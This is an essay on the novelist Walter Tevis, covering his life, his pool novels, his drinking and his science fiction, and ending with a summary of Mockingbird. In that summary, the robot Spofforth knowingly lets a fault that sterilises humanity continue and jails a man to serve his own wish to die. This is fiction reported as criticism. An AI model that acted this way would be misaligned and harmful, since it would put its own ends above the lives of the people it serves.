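# Walter Tevis: novelist, teacher and science fiction writer

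## How did a Kentucky schoolteacher come to write The Hustler?

Walter Tevis (1928–1984) was an American novelist and short-story writer who made his living for much of his life as an English teacher. He published six novels. *The Hustler* (1959) and *The Color of Money* (1984) are about pool, and *The Queen's Gambit* (1983) is about chess. The other three, *The Man Who Fell to Earth* (1963), *Mockingbird* (1980) and *The Steps of the Sun* (1983), are science fiction.

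### San Francisco and Kentucky

Tevis was born in San Francisco on 28 February 1928, according to the guide to his papers at Ohio University, which SNAC, an online directory of archives, reproduces in *Tevis, Walter S*. Tevis said the same, and the official website's *Biography* adds that he stayed proud of being born there. Some accounts wrongly make him a native of Kentucky. McDonald (2004), in *Worthington Library salutes Walter Tevis*, called him "Kentucky-born", and the Chestnut Hill Local, a Philadelphia newspaper, traced him to Bardwell, Kentucky.

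The family had roots in Madison County, Kentucky, and his parents went back there when he was ten, leaving him in a convalescent home for children at Stanford. Doctors had diagnosed rheumatic fever, a rheumatic heart and St Vitus's dance, a disorder of involuntary jerking movements that can follow the fever. Tevis remembered staying for a year and a half and spending one full year in bed. At eleven he crossed the country alone by train to rejoin his family. He went from what he called "the City of Light" to a rough school in Lexington, where other children regularly beat him up. He later recognised this move in the plot of his second novel.

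Much of what Tevis said about his early life and work comes from one interview, which *The Probabilities Archive* of KPFA, a Berkeley radio station, dates to October 1981. Richard Wolinsky, Lawrence Davidson and Richard Lupoff, who hosted a books programme on the station, recorded it at Cody's bookshop. The magazine *Brick* published it in 2003 as *An Interview with Walter Tevis*. Tevis was looking back over more than twenty years, and he liked a joke, so the dates and motives he gave need some checking against written records.

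In Lexington he made friends with Toby Kavanaugh, a boy from a rich family. According to Kentucky Monthly, Kavanaugh's father had bought a pool table to keep his son out of trouble. Tevis learned the game on it. He also read science fiction from the family's shelves, though in the 1981 interview he remembered getting it from pulp magazines, every one he could steal. He joined the Navy at seventeen and served in the Pacific in 1945 and 1946 as a carpenter's mate. He then earned a bachelor's degree in English in 1949 and a master's in 1954 at the University of Kentucky, and worked in a pool hall near the campus.

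Tevis was never much of a pool player. He graded himself B-minus and thought he had no hope against professionals. Kacey Kowars, who researched a biography of Tevis, told McDonald that St Vitus's dance had permanently damaged his coordination. When Tevis and his friend Kavanaugh went out hustling, Kowars said, Kavanaugh played and Tevis set up the games. A hustler hides his skill to win bets from weaker or overconfident opponents, so Tevis had to study the opponents, which was probably better training for a novelist than playing.

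### Stories by post

At the university Tevis also studied under A. B. Guthrie Jr., author of the western novel *The Big Sky*. He wrote a pool story for Guthrie's writing class, but accounts differ on which. Kentucky Writers Hall of Fame's *Walter Tevis* names "The Big Hustle". The Chestnut Hill Local names "The Best in the Country", and adds that Guthrie sent it to an agent and that a cheque for $350 arrived in April 1953. The newspaper makes careless mistakes elsewhere, but this account draws on a memoir by his first wife, Jamie Griggs Tevis, who was there when the cheque came. The dates also favour "The Best in the Country". *Esquire* ran it in November 1954, nine months before *Collier's* ran "The Big Hustle", and Lilly Library's *Tevis mss., 1945-1985*, the catalogue of his papers at Indiana University, lists a letter from Guthrie to Tevis dated 1 June 1952.

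By the time the money arrived, Tevis was teaching at the high school in Carlisle, Kentucky, one of four small-town schools where he worked. He taught English, the sciences and physical education, as the school needed. Griggs taught home economics there, and the two married in December 1952. (The Ohio University guide gives that year, but the Hall of Fame gives 1957.) A teacher in Carlisle earned about $200 a month, so one story had brought in nearly two months' pay.

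After school Tevis went to Gaunce's Pool Room. Don Dampier, one of his students, told Kentucky Monthly that he and other boys sometimes slipped in to watch, although good boys weren't supposed to be in a poolroom. Wayne Gaunce, whose parents owned the place, recalled that Tevis "wasn't actually that good of a player, but he loved it." Strangers came through looking to play for money, including Tibbs Goodpasture from Dayton and a man who went by "Des Moines Iowa" Curley.

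Tevis later returned to the University of Kentucky as a graduate student and teaching assistant, and then edited publications for the state highway department. He found that job dull and wrote fiction whenever he could. Between November 1954 and December 1958, magazines as different as *Redbook*, *Playboy*, *The Saturday Evening Post* and *Galaxy Science Fiction* published at least thirteen of his stories. *Walter Tevis* (Laskowski, 2023) dates Tevis's first published fiction to 1957, which is correct only for his science fiction.

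Tevis hardly dealt with editors at the science fiction magazines. He told Wolinsky and colleagues that he wrote the stories, sent them off "and I prayed for a cheque". He could recall no editorial help or interference, and he met almost no other science fiction writers. But he did have an agent, who, according to the Chestnut Hill Local, told him to turn "The Best in the Country" into a novel.

The novel drew on several of Tevis's pool stories. "The Big Hustle", a two-page story published in *Collier's* on 5 August 1955, describes a high-stakes match between an old player, Ned Bales, and a youngster who goes by Hot Springs Babe. In January 1957 *Playboy* published another pool story as "The Hustler". Tevis had called it "The Actors", which fits men who make their living by pretending to play badly. Its plot differs a good deal from the novel's. In 1981 Tevis still did not want to reprint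 the pool stories, partly because he had borrowed from them for the novel and they were too similar to one another.

### "The Big Bounce"

Tevis's science fiction from these years was a different sort of writing, and "The Big Bounce" (*Galaxy*, February 1958) is a good example. The idea came from the first air conditioner he ever bought. He realised he would have to pay for electricity to take energy out of his room, which struck him as horrendous, because heat is energy and somebody ought to be able to use it. So for the story he invented a rubbery compound that cools each time it bounces and comes off the floor faster than it landed.

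An ordinary ball does the reverse. Each bounce turns some of its motion into heat, so it rises less each time and finally lies still. If this ran backwards, a little cooling would lift the ball a long way. A kilogram of rubber gives up roughly 2,000 joules when it cools by one degree Celsius, which is enough to lift it about 200 metres.

The ball obeys the first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy, because it loses as much energy in heat as it gains in motion. Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, who had trained as a chemist, told Tevis that it was still impossible because it broke the second law. Tevis's defence, as he told it in 1981, was that he had been in another state, where that law didn't apply. In one standard form, the second law is that no process can take heat from a body at a single temperature and turn all of it into work with no other effect. Heat is the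 disordered motion of molecules. For the ball to speed up, vast numbers of them would have to push the same way at the same moment, bounce after bounce, which is so unlikely that it never happens. A real engine turns only part of the heat into work and lets the rest flow to something colder, but Tevis's ball starts at room temperature in a room with nothing colder in it.

Tevis was still fond of these stories, but he had become suspicious of them. When he wrote them, he had loved to start from a simple "what if?", usually an odd substance or invention, and work out the consequences. He later thought this had been "a way of staying away from my feelings". He was a strong chess player in those days, and he believed he had used the same part of his mind for chess and for the stories. His judgment was made in hindsight and is a little hard on a good comic idea, but it helps to explain why his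 first novel grew out of the pool stories instead.

### What The Hustler is about

Harper published *The Hustler* in January 1959. Its hero, "Fast Eddie" Felson, is a young hustler from Oakland, California, who travels the country with an older partner. He goes to Bennington's, a pool hall in Chicago, to challenge Minnesota Fats, the best player in the country. They play for forty hours. At one point Eddie is $18,000 ahead, but he gets drunk and loses it all. He leaves his partner and moves in with Sarah, a student he has met in a bus station. Bert, a professional gambler, tells Eddie that he lost because he has talent but lacks character, and because some part of him was eager for an excuse to lose.

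Eddie ignores this and goes back to hustling. One night he wins too spectacularly in the wrong poolroom, and the losers break his thumbs. After they heal, he lets Bert back him against Findlay, a rich man in Lexington. Findlay turns out to play billiards, on a table without pockets, instead of pool, and to be something of a hustler himself. Eddie watches him falter, understands what Bert meant, and wins even though his thumbs hurt. Then he goes back to Chicago and beats Fats with his own money. Bert demands a share, Eddie refuses, and the book ends with the quarrel unsettled.

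Tevis gave Eastern Kentucky University a collection of pages that includes a handwritten list of five notes to himself. In the third, he describes the novel as "a book about the limitations of talent", and about how a young man learns of them. The plot closely matches this description. Nobody in the book doubts Eddie's skill, which gives him a chance of winning, but what happens after thirty hours depends on something else. He beats Fats at the second attempt, but not because he has become a better shot.

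In January 1959, the reviewer for *Time*'s Books page called the moral "obviously sententious", the love story a cliché and the prose sometimes "too painfully exact", but found the poolroom scenes vivid. That seems fair, since Tevis had written the moral down as a numbered item. Rex Lardner in *The New York Times* had fewer reservations and called the book "a fine, swift, wanton, offbeat novel".

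Readers took The Hustler for reporting, which Tevis always resisted. He told Wolinsky and colleagues that he had made up much of the poolroom world and that real pool rooms had since come to resemble his. He had heard of at least two hustlers whose thumbs were broken after the book came out, and of none before. The parts he admitted were autobiographical were less obvious. Oakland stood for San Francisco. Eddie's helpless dependence on Sarah after his thumbs are broken came from Tevis's experience as a sick child in bed, and Sarah perhaps represented Tevis's mother. He noticed none of this until he read the book afterwards.

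### The typescript

Eastern Kentucky University's library holds a typescript draft of the novel. The catalogue entry, *Tevis, Walter S*, describes corrections in the author's hand that change the title and the ending, among other things, but it doesn't say what the new ending was. Because Tevis made more changes before publication, the cataloguers thought this was probably a first draft. The library acquired it on 27 July 1967. Dyer's *Myth vs Reality*, a 2019 article for the magazine *Billiards Digest*, gives the year as 1968, but the library's own date is more reliable.

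The typed title is "The Brilliant Green", the colour of the cloth on a pool table. Tevis crossed it out and wrote "The Hustler" in ink. The book seems to have had another title as well, because the Chestnut Hill Local reports that it was called "In a Green Shade" when he signed the contract, for an advance of $1,000. That phrase comes from Andrew Marvell's poem "The Garden". Tevis had written a paper on Marvell's reputation for a class at the University of Kentucky in August 1955, the same week that *Collier's* ran "The Big Hustle". His graduate studies and his time in poolrooms evidently both went into the novel.

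The other notes are practical. One is a reminder to clarify how little Bert knows about Findlay's game. The last reads, in full, "Do something about the turtle". Dyer searched the published novel for turtles and found two: a pet that Sarah keeps in a glass bowl, and Turtle Baker, the thug who breaks Eddie's thumbs.

### Who was Minnesota Fats?

The same typescript revived an old dispute over who had inspired the characters in *The Hustler*. Rudolf Wanderone, the son of Swiss immigrants in Manhattan, was a pool hustler whom other players had long called New York Fats. After the film came out in 1961, witnesses saw him picketing a drive-in cinema near his home in Illinois, claiming that the film had stolen his identity. He told reporters, and later said in his memoirs, that he was the model for Minnesota Fats. He took the name and made a career of it, with endorsements and televised matches.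 Other men claimed to be the model for Fast Eddie.

The claim made Tevis furious. In a foreword to the 1976 edition, he called it ridiculous and wrote that he had invented the character, "name and all", just as Disney had invented Donald Duck. Kowars told McDonald that Tevis insisted on such a preface in later editions. Tevis made the same comparison in the 1981 interview, saying that people who asked when he had first met Minnesota Fats might as well ask Walt Disney when he met Donald.

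For decades most people who cared about pool believed him. Then Derek Kirunchyk, a police officer at Eastern Kentucky University and a tournament player, watched a video of Wanderone arguing on television that Minnesota Fats was "none other than New York Fats". He remembered seeing that name in a manuscript he had leafed through years before, and went back to it in 2019. On page 78 Tevis had twice typed "New York Fats", struck out "New York" by hand and written "Minnesota" above it. The older name also appears on pages 36, 39, 48 and 100, and in a few places Tevis forgot to cross it out.

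This seriously weakens Tevis's claim that he made up Minnesota Fats, "name and all". He did coin the name, but he based it on a nickname that a living hustler already used, and he didn't mention this in any of the denials quoted above. Dyer, who published the discovery, also thinks that Tevis probably saw Wanderone on one of his pool trips and put parts of him into the book. He points out that the Fats of the novel, in his sports shirt, looks more like Wanderone than the film actor in the dark suit did.

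The only evidence anyone has produced for a meeting is a fat man in a sports shirt, which is weak. Tevis could easily have heard the name in conversation. In a pool players' forum discussion of the *Billiards Digest* article, Figueroa argued that young players always know of famous hustlers they have never seen. Another member wrote that "The Best in the Country" already mentions "New York Fats", though not as a main character. A forum post is a weak source, but if it is right, Tevis had the nickname by 1954 and created the character later. The name could even be a coincidence, since hustlers' nicknames commonly drew on a place and a body shape.

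In the novel, Fats jerks his head in a sudden, convulsive tic every ten seconds or so. Dyer does not trace this to Wanderone, and it may have come from Tevis himself, who had St Vitus's dance as a boy. Why Tevis changed the character's name is also guesswork. He may have known of a real New York Fats and worried about using the name, or he may just have liked the sound of Minnesota. Most likely, Wanderone supplied a nickname, knowingly or not, and Tevis supplied the rest. The typescript does not support Wanderone's larger claim, because according to TCM's *The Hustler*, the film channel's history of the production, Wanderone became Minnesota Fats only after the film had made the name famous.

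### The film

Robert Rossen's film opened in New York on 25 September 1961, with Paul Newman as Eddie, Jackie Gleason as Fats, Piper Laurie as Sarah and George C. Scott as Bert. It moves the pool hall from Chicago to New York and, more importantly, changes what happens to Sarah. She stays in Chicago in the novel and is alive at the end, but in the film she travels to Kentucky with Eddie and Bert, Bert torments her, and she kills herself. Eddie still learns that talent is not enough, but he learns it through guilt, and his last match against Fats becomes a kind of reckoning with Bert. Tevis's colder idea, that Bert was right about winning, largely disappears.

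Tevis does not appear to have written the screenplay, although the Ohio University guide in SNAC lists him as receiving the Screen Writers' Annual Award in 1961 for the adaptation. The studio's publicity book, 20th Century Fox's *The Hustler* (1961), credits the screenplay to Sidney Carroll and Rossen, who won the Writers Guild of America award for the best-written American drama of 1961. That award names Tevis only as the author of the novel, and somebody compiling the guide probably mistook this for a screenwriting credit.

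The film received nine Academy Award nominations and won two, for black-and-white cinematography and art direction. (The Chestnut Hill Local says it won five, including Best Picture, but that award went to *West Side Story*.) Bowling alleys began adding pool tables, and according to Kowars, the manufacturer Brunswick fell six months behind on orders. Kentucky Monthly reports that Tevis received $25,000 for the film rights. At a Carlisle teacher's salary of $200 a month, he would have needed more than ten years to earn that much.

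## Why did seventeen years pass between his second novel and his third?

Tevis published *The Man Who Fell to Earth* in 1963 and no other book until his third novel, *Mockingbird*, in January 1980. He usually blamed alcohol for the gap. People who knew him have also blamed his job and his low opinion of what he had already written. The drinking and the low opinion both date from the years just after *The Hustler*.

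### Iowa and Mexico

After one successful novel, Tevis enrolled at the Iowa Writers' Workshop, the University of Iowa's graduate programme for writers. The Kentucky Writers Hall of Fame and EBSCO, a reference publisher, both date his Master of Fine Arts degree to 1960. The Lilly Library lists a paper, dated 5 August 1961, that he wrote at Iowa about a William Faulkner story, so he may have stayed on after his degree.

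Donald Justice, a poet who taught at Iowa, found it "bizarre" that Tevis, who had already published *The Hustler*, was sitting among unpublished beginners and hoping to become a serious writer. The story, which Kowars passed on to McDonald, is believable except for its claim that Tevis had also published *The Man Who Fell to Earth* by then, at 31. He was 34 or 35 when that novel came out.

Tevis told Shirley Williams, who profiled him for the Louisville *Courier-Journal* in January 1980, that he then grabbed the money from the film, took his family to Mexico and discovered gin at 80 cents a litre. He said he was drunk for eight months and wrote *The Man Who Fell to Earth* only after sobering up. He gave Wolinsky and colleagues the same account the next year. If he was still at Iowa in August 1961, the eight months ended in the spring of 1962 at the earliest, which left him little more than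 a year to write and publish the book.

But *Queen's Gambit author was amazingly diverse*, a Chestnut Hill Local article that draws on his first wife's memoir, reports that the novel grew out of an unfinished manuscript called "Immigrant" that Tevis took to Mexico. The critic Michael Dirda writes in *The writer of The Queen's Gambit* that Tevis was still drinking heavily when he finished it.

Tevis's version probably deserves more weight than Dirda's, since he gave it twice and it agrees with everything else he said about drinking and writing. But he gave it as a recovered alcoholic, nearly twenty years later, and "sobered up" may have meant only that he drank less. In the 1981 interview he said he had been "on the threshold of alcoholism" at the time of writing, which suggests he was still drinking.

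### The Man Who Fell to Earth

The novel's hero, who calls himself Thomas Jerome Newton, comes from Anthea, a planet that nuclear war and drought have almost emptied. He travels to Earth alone to build a spacecraft that can fetch the last Antheans before they die out. He looks nearly human, but Earth's gravity is stronger than Anthea's, so even moving about hurts him.

Newton lands in Kentucky with a great deal of knowledge and no money. He sells some valuables and takes his inventions to Oliver Farnsworth, a patent attorney. By patenting Anthean technology as his own, Newton gets exclusive rights to it for a fixed number of years and can collect the profits while ordinary factories do the work. He uses the money to build a corporation, World Enterprises, which starts work on the spacecraft. The plan depends on secrecy, but the enormous wealth it requires attracts attention.

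Newton is lonely. A woman named Betty Jo keeps him company, and from her he picks up human habits, including drinking, which he gradually loses control of. Nathan Bryce, a scientist whose career has stalled, becomes curious about products that seem too advanced for anyone on Earth to have invented. He tracks Newton down and works out that he isn't human. Newton admits it and explains his mission.

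The government has also been watching Newton, and its agents seize him before the ship is ready. The doctors who examine him leave him permanently blind. By the time the government lets him go, the delay has wrecked the timetable for the rescue. He is still rich, but he has lost the will to go on, and he drinks more than ever. When Bryce finds him again at the end, Newton has recorded a last message to Anthea, which he will never see again.

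Tevis has Newton drinking well before the arrest, so the government isn't solely to blame, and it's never clear that he would have finished the ship if everyone had left him alone. The Nation's *The Walter Tevis Renaissance* ranks the book among the greatest American novels about alcoholism, and on this reading the spaceship plot mainly gives a drinker something important to fail at.

Hardcover publishers turned the novel down. Gold Medal Books, an imprint of Fawcett, published it as a paperback original, with no earlier hardcover edition. The science fiction magazines reviewed it with some reservations. In *Analog*, P. Schuyler Miller thought the premise was old but Newton was a fully developed character, and he objected to some of the astronomy. In *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, Avram Davidson found much of the novel familiar and preferred Tevis's short story "Far From Home",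 though the novel's ending surprised and moved him.

Miller's complaint would not have bothered Tevis. In an interview excerpted in *Walter Tevis: A Writer's Gambit*, a documentary by the Kentucky public broadcaster KET, he said he didn't much care where Newton was from. One of the things that mattered most to him was that Newton looks up at the night sky and can't tell which star is his own.

The novel's standing has risen a good deal since. The Hall of Fame quotes James Sallis, a crime writer and critic, who placed it among the finest science fiction novels and found it heartbreaking. It also says the book was "named the best science fiction novel of 1963", without saying who named it. The Hugo Award, the best-known prize in the field, went to Clifford Simak's *Way Station*.

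Tevis called *The Man Who Fell to Earth* "a very disguised autobiography". He told Wolinsky and colleagues that Newton's fall to Earth stood for his own childhood move from San Francisco to Kentucky, and that Newton's frailty under Earth's gravity was his own when he entered a rough Kentucky school after a year in bed. He had not intended these parallels, and said that seeing them when he read the proofs "just knocked me over".

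He also described the book as the private story of his becoming an alcoholic. This claim is stranger than the one about childhood, because most of that story hadn't happened yet in 1962. Newton ends the book rich from an early success, unable to finish his great project, and drinking. Tevis spent much of the next decade in a milder version of the same position. He was less pleased to notice that he had unconsciously borrowed from *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a film about another thin, kindly visitor from space.

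### Five options and a film

Producers liked the book more than hardcover publishers had. Tevis sold five film options on it, each giving a producer the exclusive right, for a limited time, to buy the film rights. If the producer failed to get a film going in time, Tevis kept the payment and could sell the option again. He made more from the options than from sales of the book. Over the years he and the producers talked about Peter O'Toole and Oskar Werner for the part of Newton. James Coburn wrote offering what Tevis called "a piffling sum", but someone else held the option.

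Nicolas Roeg finally directed the film, which came out in 1976 with the rock singer David Bowie as Newton. Tevis gave it a C-plus, but he thought Bowie "terrific" and called the choice "genius casting". He would never have thought of casting Bowie, whom he knew mainly from the music his children played over his protests.

Tevis's quarrel was with Roeg, who he thought believed that "it isn't art if you can understand it". Tevis thought of his science fiction as parable. He pointed out that people may argue for centuries over what a parable of Jesus means, but nobody wonders who lost the sheep, and that the same was true of Kafka. He complained that in Roeg's film you often couldn't tell what was happening.

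Even so, parts of it made him cry, including a scene in which Newton vomits into a hotel wastebasket, as Tevis himself had done. By then he had been sober for about a year.

The film did little to help the novel. Tevis told Williams that the New York premiere was full of teenagers who had come expecting Bowie to sing. Avon, the paperback publisher, put Bowie on the cover and printed his name about twice as large as Tevis's. Tevis had advised against it because he thought Bowie fans were unlikely to read books.

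### Teaching at Ohio University

Tevis spent most of the seventeen years teaching at Ohio University in Athens, a small town in south-eastern Ohio. *WOUB to hold virtual screening of Walter Tevis documentary*, a 2021 notice from the university, records that he taught English literature and creative writing there from 1965 to 1978. The family could at last buy a house, and Tevis had a studio behind it with a chessboard.

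Tevis was a good teacher. Ohio University made him a University Professor, which was a teaching prize there, though at some American universities the title is a rank for eminent scholars. A former colleague explains in the documentary that students chose the winners and that the competition was stiff. Tevis would not guarantee that a writing class could turn someone off the street into a writer, but he said he got "terribly" excited by a student with a gift for a good sentence.

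Students liked Tevis and worried about him. Michael Krasny, a student who later became a radio host in San Francisco, said in the Mountain View Voice's *Inside The Queen's Gambit* (2020) that he was generous and kind, and "somewhat of a tormented soul". Jim Gorman, another student, remembered him reading everything and always talking about chess players. The article says that students never directly encountered his alcoholism, but two others did.

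In *Queen's Gambit*, the illustrator Kevin McCloskey recalls taking Tevis's writing class in 1970. At the end of term Tevis invited the students to his house, came downstairs with a six-pack of weak beer and asked who wanted one. When nobody spoke, he told them they had to drink it, because he was an alcoholic and couldn't have it in the house. McCloskey drank a beer or two to help him out, then read aloud a story about a Chinese pinball machine that hypnotises its players into becoming assassins. Tevis said he enjoyed it.

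Ferry (2020), who took a term off from classes to write under Tevis's supervision, recalls in *Walter Tevis, Vincent Van Gogh and Me* that Tevis used to joke that he drank every day of the year except New Year's Eve. On New Year's Day he served brunch and toasted his hungover friends. Ferry places this in the 1960s but gives Tevis's age as forty-two, which would make it 1970 or early 1971. If the age is right, Tevis was joking about his drinking at about the time he was trying to clear the beer out of his house.

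Tevis's closest friend among writers was a colleague, Daniel Keyes, who wrote the novel *Flowers for Algernon*. They played chess, poker and pool and, according to Tevis, saw each other all the time. They were too competitive to try writing together. Keyes later spoke at Tevis's memorial service.

### Drink, teaching and doubt

Tevis blamed the gap on his drinking. When Williams asked whether he could write while he was drinking, he said, "One drink and the typewriter was completely out of the question." The Los Angeles Times' *Homage to Fast Eddie's Father*, a 1987 tribute, accepts this explanation. In an interview used in the documentary, Tevis said that he never went into a classroom drunk, but that he quietly got drunk in his armchair almost every night and then passed out. One of his children recalled having to wake him for dinner at six. Because he taught during the day, he had to write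 in the evenings or the holidays, and he spent most of his evenings drinking.

But drinking can't be the whole explanation. According to the Chestnut Hill Local, he warned Jamie when they married in 1952 that she shouldn't expect him to stop drinking, yet he published *The Hustler* and more than a dozen stories in the next seven years. The drinking no doubt grew worse, but in 1981, after years of sobriety, he told Wolinsky and colleagues that he was suffering from "a pretty serious block" and had a terrible time getting himself to work. In another interview, Tevis himself said that he kept starting novels at Ohio and couldn't finish them, and that "part of it was the drinking".

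Kowars blamed teaching. He told McDonald that Tevis left his best work in the classroom and "just couldn't write and teach at the same time". This isn't literally true, because Tevis had sold his first stories while teaching in Kentucky high schools. But his finances had changed since then. In Carlisle, one story could bring in nearly two months' pay. At Ohio he had a professor's salary and, every few years, another option cheque for a novel he had already written, so for most of his time there he wasn't badly in need of money. When an interviewer in the mid-1970s asked whether he wrote every day, he replied that he wrote only when inspired or in need of money.

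In the same filmed interview, Tevis described himself as primarily a teacher who wrote on the side. He then wondered whether he told himself this "as an excuse for losing", so that he would never have to commit himself fully to writing, and added that he was probably too old to change. Bert says much the same to Eddie in *The Hustler*, published some fifteen years earlier, and Tevis seems to have known that it applied to him.

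The third explanation is that he had a low opinion of his own books. According to Kowars, he did not regard the first two as serious literature, and he once called himself a "good American writer of the second rank". "I'm no William Faulkner," he told Ferry, and predicted that nobody would be reading him in fifty years. He also agreed with an interviewer that the success of *The Hustler* had been "possibly bigger than I could handle".

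There is plenty of evidence that he felt this way, but much less that it stopped him writing. He already had these doubts at Iowa and still wrote *The Man Who Fell to Earth*. They may help explain why he kept abandoning novels, since a writer who wants each book to prove he is serious will find reasons to give up on most of them. But that's a guess, and drinking would explain the abandoned novels just as well.

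### What he wrote during the gap

People who write about Tevis often call these years a silence, and The Nation goes as far as saying that he wrote no novels in the 1970s. He certainly published little. "The Scholar's Disciple" came out in 1969 in *College English*, a journal for university teachers, and "The King Is Dead" in *Playboy* in 1973. Tevis remembered writing roughly three stories in his thirteen years at Ohio, so he may have written one more that he never sold. He also travelled to chess tournaments as an occasional reporter, according to the Mountain View Voice. One was a national tournament in Las Vegas, which he later used in *The Queen's Gambit*.

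The Lilly Library's catalogue of his papers lists two unpublished novels, "And So I Die Next" and "Wit's End/Drunk". Each has an outline and a manuscript, so these were more than false starts. The catalogue gives no date for either, so we can't be sure they are the novels he couldn't finish at Ohio. The title "Drunk" doesn't settle the date, since he could have written the book while he was drinking or after he stopped.

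One of Tevis's unpublished novels may belong to a later period. In an interview from the last year or so of his life, he said that he had written six books in six years in New York, but he published only five after moving there, including a story collection. The sixth may have been one of the unpublished novels, or he may have been counting a screenplay or rounding up.

The catalogue also lists twenty unpublished stories and more than a dozen fragments, all undated, and many of these could come from the 1950s. One poem, titled "Jamie After Sixteen Years", is probably from 1968 or 1969, since he met and married Jamie in 1952. Other poems are called "Drunk Poem Number One" and "The Spirit Moves Fearfully Toward Sobriety". So he did write during the gap, though it is impossible to say how much, and he finished very little that anyone would publish.

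### Sobriety and the first drafts of Mockingbird

In January 1980 Williams reported that Tevis had been "on the wagon" for nearly five years, which puts his last drink in about the first half of 1975. He had checked himself into a treatment centre in Columbus, Ohio. He said later that he was already sober when he arrived but felt wretched, and that the staff helped him through it. He claimed not to have had a drink since. One of his children thought he might have slipped a couple of times, but agreed that the clinic was the turning point.

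By the autumn of 1977, Tevis was at least two years sober, still a professor at Ohio, and well into writing *Mockingbird*, as its drafts show. The Lilly Library has three early versions, including an undated one that it calls the earliest and another from about October 1977. It also has a revised opening from when the book was called "Reader".

The order of events supports Tevis's own explanation better than Kowars's. Within about two and a half years of giving up drinking, he had produced several versions of a book while still employed. If teaching had been the main obstacle, he should have made no progress until he resigned. Teaching may well have slowed him down, and he may have needed to leave to finish the book. The drafts don't show whether he did, because the catalogue doesn't date the final manuscript. They also don't rule out that he changed his mind about his talent, which a library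 catalogue wouldn't record.

The gap in his writing was also shorter than the gap in his publishing, because he spent about two of the seventeen years finishing *Mockingbird* and getting it into print. He had started writing again in Athens at least several months before he left for New York in 1978, although the first edition of *The Queen's Gambit*, which McCloskey quotes, describes him as giving up his post "with some trepidation" in order "to start writing again".

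## What does Mockingbird say about machines that look after people?

Tevis began *Mockingbird* (1980) while he was still teaching in Ohio. The novel is set in the twenty-fifth century, mostly in New York, where robots run whatever still works. Weeds have broken up the pavements of Fifth Avenue, no bridge reaches Brooklyn, and the buildings are dark at night. The decline came from people handing their work to machines, not from war. By the time the machines began to wear out, nobody remembered how to repair them.

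### A world on tranquillisers

The robots come in numbered models called Makes. The simplest can do little more than open a door, Make Fours do menial work, and Make Sevens run schools and shops. People have little left to do. They smoke marijuana, watch abstract shapes on wall-sized televisions, and take tranquillisers called sopors at the first sign of unease.

They learned these habits as children in dormitory schools, which taught "Inwardness, Privacy, Self-fulfillment, Pleasure", according to BingeBooks' online extract of *Mockingbird*'s opening chapter. The review site Science Fiction Ruminations quotes two of the slogans, "Don't ask-relax" and "Alone is best". The schools recommend quick sex, but it is rude to look anyone in the eye and a crime to live with a lover.

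Reading is also a crime, though hardly anyone has heard of it. When a man telephones New York University to offer a course in it, two senior officials struggle to remember the word. People seem calm but are wretched. Groups of three drug themselves and burn to death in the street, and a few passers-by stop to look. The only children at the Bronx Zoo are the same five robots every week, dressed in white shirts, eating ice cream and shouting about the elephant.

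### Spofforth's position

Robert Spofforth, who deals with the call about reading, is a dean at the university and the last Make Nine, the most advanced model of robot. Engineers had recorded the brain of a brilliant, melancholy colleague named Paisley, erased his memories and as much of his personality as they could from the recording, and copied the rest into a hundred metal brains. Some "fragments of old dreams, yearnings, anxieties" remained, because removing them would have damaged something useful. Spofforth's brain went into a body grown in a steel tank. The body is that of a handsome black man, but it stops ageing at thirty, can regrow a finger and has no reproductive organs.

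The other Make Nines killed themselves or went mad. The engineers responded by altering the last one, Spofforth, so that he couldn't kill himself, rather than concluding that the minds they had copied were suffering. Every spring, for more than a century, Spofforth has climbed the Empire State Building and tried to jump, and every time his legs have stopped near the edge. Tevis writes in the first chapter that "only a human being could make him die".

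He must also go on living as long as there are people to serve. He thinks he could die if they were all gone, though he isn't certain. That is the only escape he can see, even though nobody designed him to wish people harm.

### Who stopped the births?

The scene in which Spofforth explains himself, which appears in full in the Spanish translation, Tevis's *El pajaro burlón* (1982), is more exact than plot summaries, which tend to describe him as a deliberate exterminator. The encyclopedia article *Mockingbird (Tevis novel)*, for instance, describes him as engineering the end of the human race.

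Spofforth once ran Population Control, where ageing computers kept a daily census and controlled the birth rate by adding a contraceptive to the sopor pills when pregnancies rose and leaving it out when they fell. About thirty years before the story, a resistor failed in the amplifier that received the census signal. Since then, the system has registered the population as too high and suppressed births. The dormitory schools also sterilised nearly all of the last generation.

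Mary Lou, the pregnant woman he tells this to, asks whether he is the reason no children are born, and he says yes. When she asks whether he could have repaired the resistor, he says he doesn't know, because he never tried. So he did not start the collapse in births, but he understood the fault and let it continue because it suited him. His "I don't know" is a little evasive, since he then admits that he could stop the contraceptive pills worldwide.

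People had caused much of the depopulation before the resistor failed. Science Fiction Ruminations reprints a list from the novel of six causes, which includes fears of overpopulation, the disappearance of the family and "a widespread desire to avoid responsibilities", but not robots. SFcrowsnest, another review site, blames "passing control to robots". That partly explains the decline, because it is why no human noticed the fault, but people had already lost interest in having children.

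### Bentley and Mary Lou

Paul Bentley, the man on the telephone, taught himself to read in Ohio. He was looking through his university's old pornographic films for a course when he found a sealed box that held a film of a schoolteacher, a set of word cards and four children's readers. In the film, the teacher writes a word on the board and the class says it aloud. Bentley kept replaying it until he understood that the marks stood for words. Later he understood that the letters stood for sounds.

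Spofforth won't let Bentley teach this to anyone. He puts him in a library basement to read the title cards of silent films into a recorder, and Bentley's diary of the job is some of the funniest writing in the book. Bentley has never needed a number above nineteen. When 1918 keeps appearing in connection with war, he wonders whether a war could have lasted 1,918 days. One card, about a baby with croup, makes him realise that he can't remember when he last saw a baby. Another reads "Only the mockingbird sings at the edge of the woods", which makes him sad even though he has no idea what a mockingbird is.

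At the zoo Bentley meets Mary Lou, who ran away from her dormitory and lives on sandwiches from a faulty machine. She has discovered that a robot will go away if she tells it to. Bentley teaches her to read and they move in together. Spofforth, who is also the last working Detector, or policeman, sends Bentley to prison and takes Mary Lou to live with him.

Spofforth later tells her that he wanted to live as the man whose dreams he carries might have lived. He had hired Bentley to read the films for much the same reason, to get closer to that man's past. Bentley comes to New York because the engineers failed to erase every trace of Paisley, and there he fathers a child who could keep Spofforth alive for another seventy years.

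Bentley escapes and follows the coast north, then spends some months with the Baleens, a Christian clan who live off the stock of a huge underground shopping mall. They spent ten years removing its robots, which they call agents of Satan, but they still keep sopors in candy dishes and sit in silence every evening in front of the television. They are warmer than New Yorkers and often touch one another, but they have almost nothing to say. Annabel does most of the housework and gets no thanks, and Bentley thinks the others would hardly notice if a robot replaced her. She kills herself. The episode makes it hard to read the novel as simply hostile to machines, because getting rid of the robots has solved few of the Baleens' problems.

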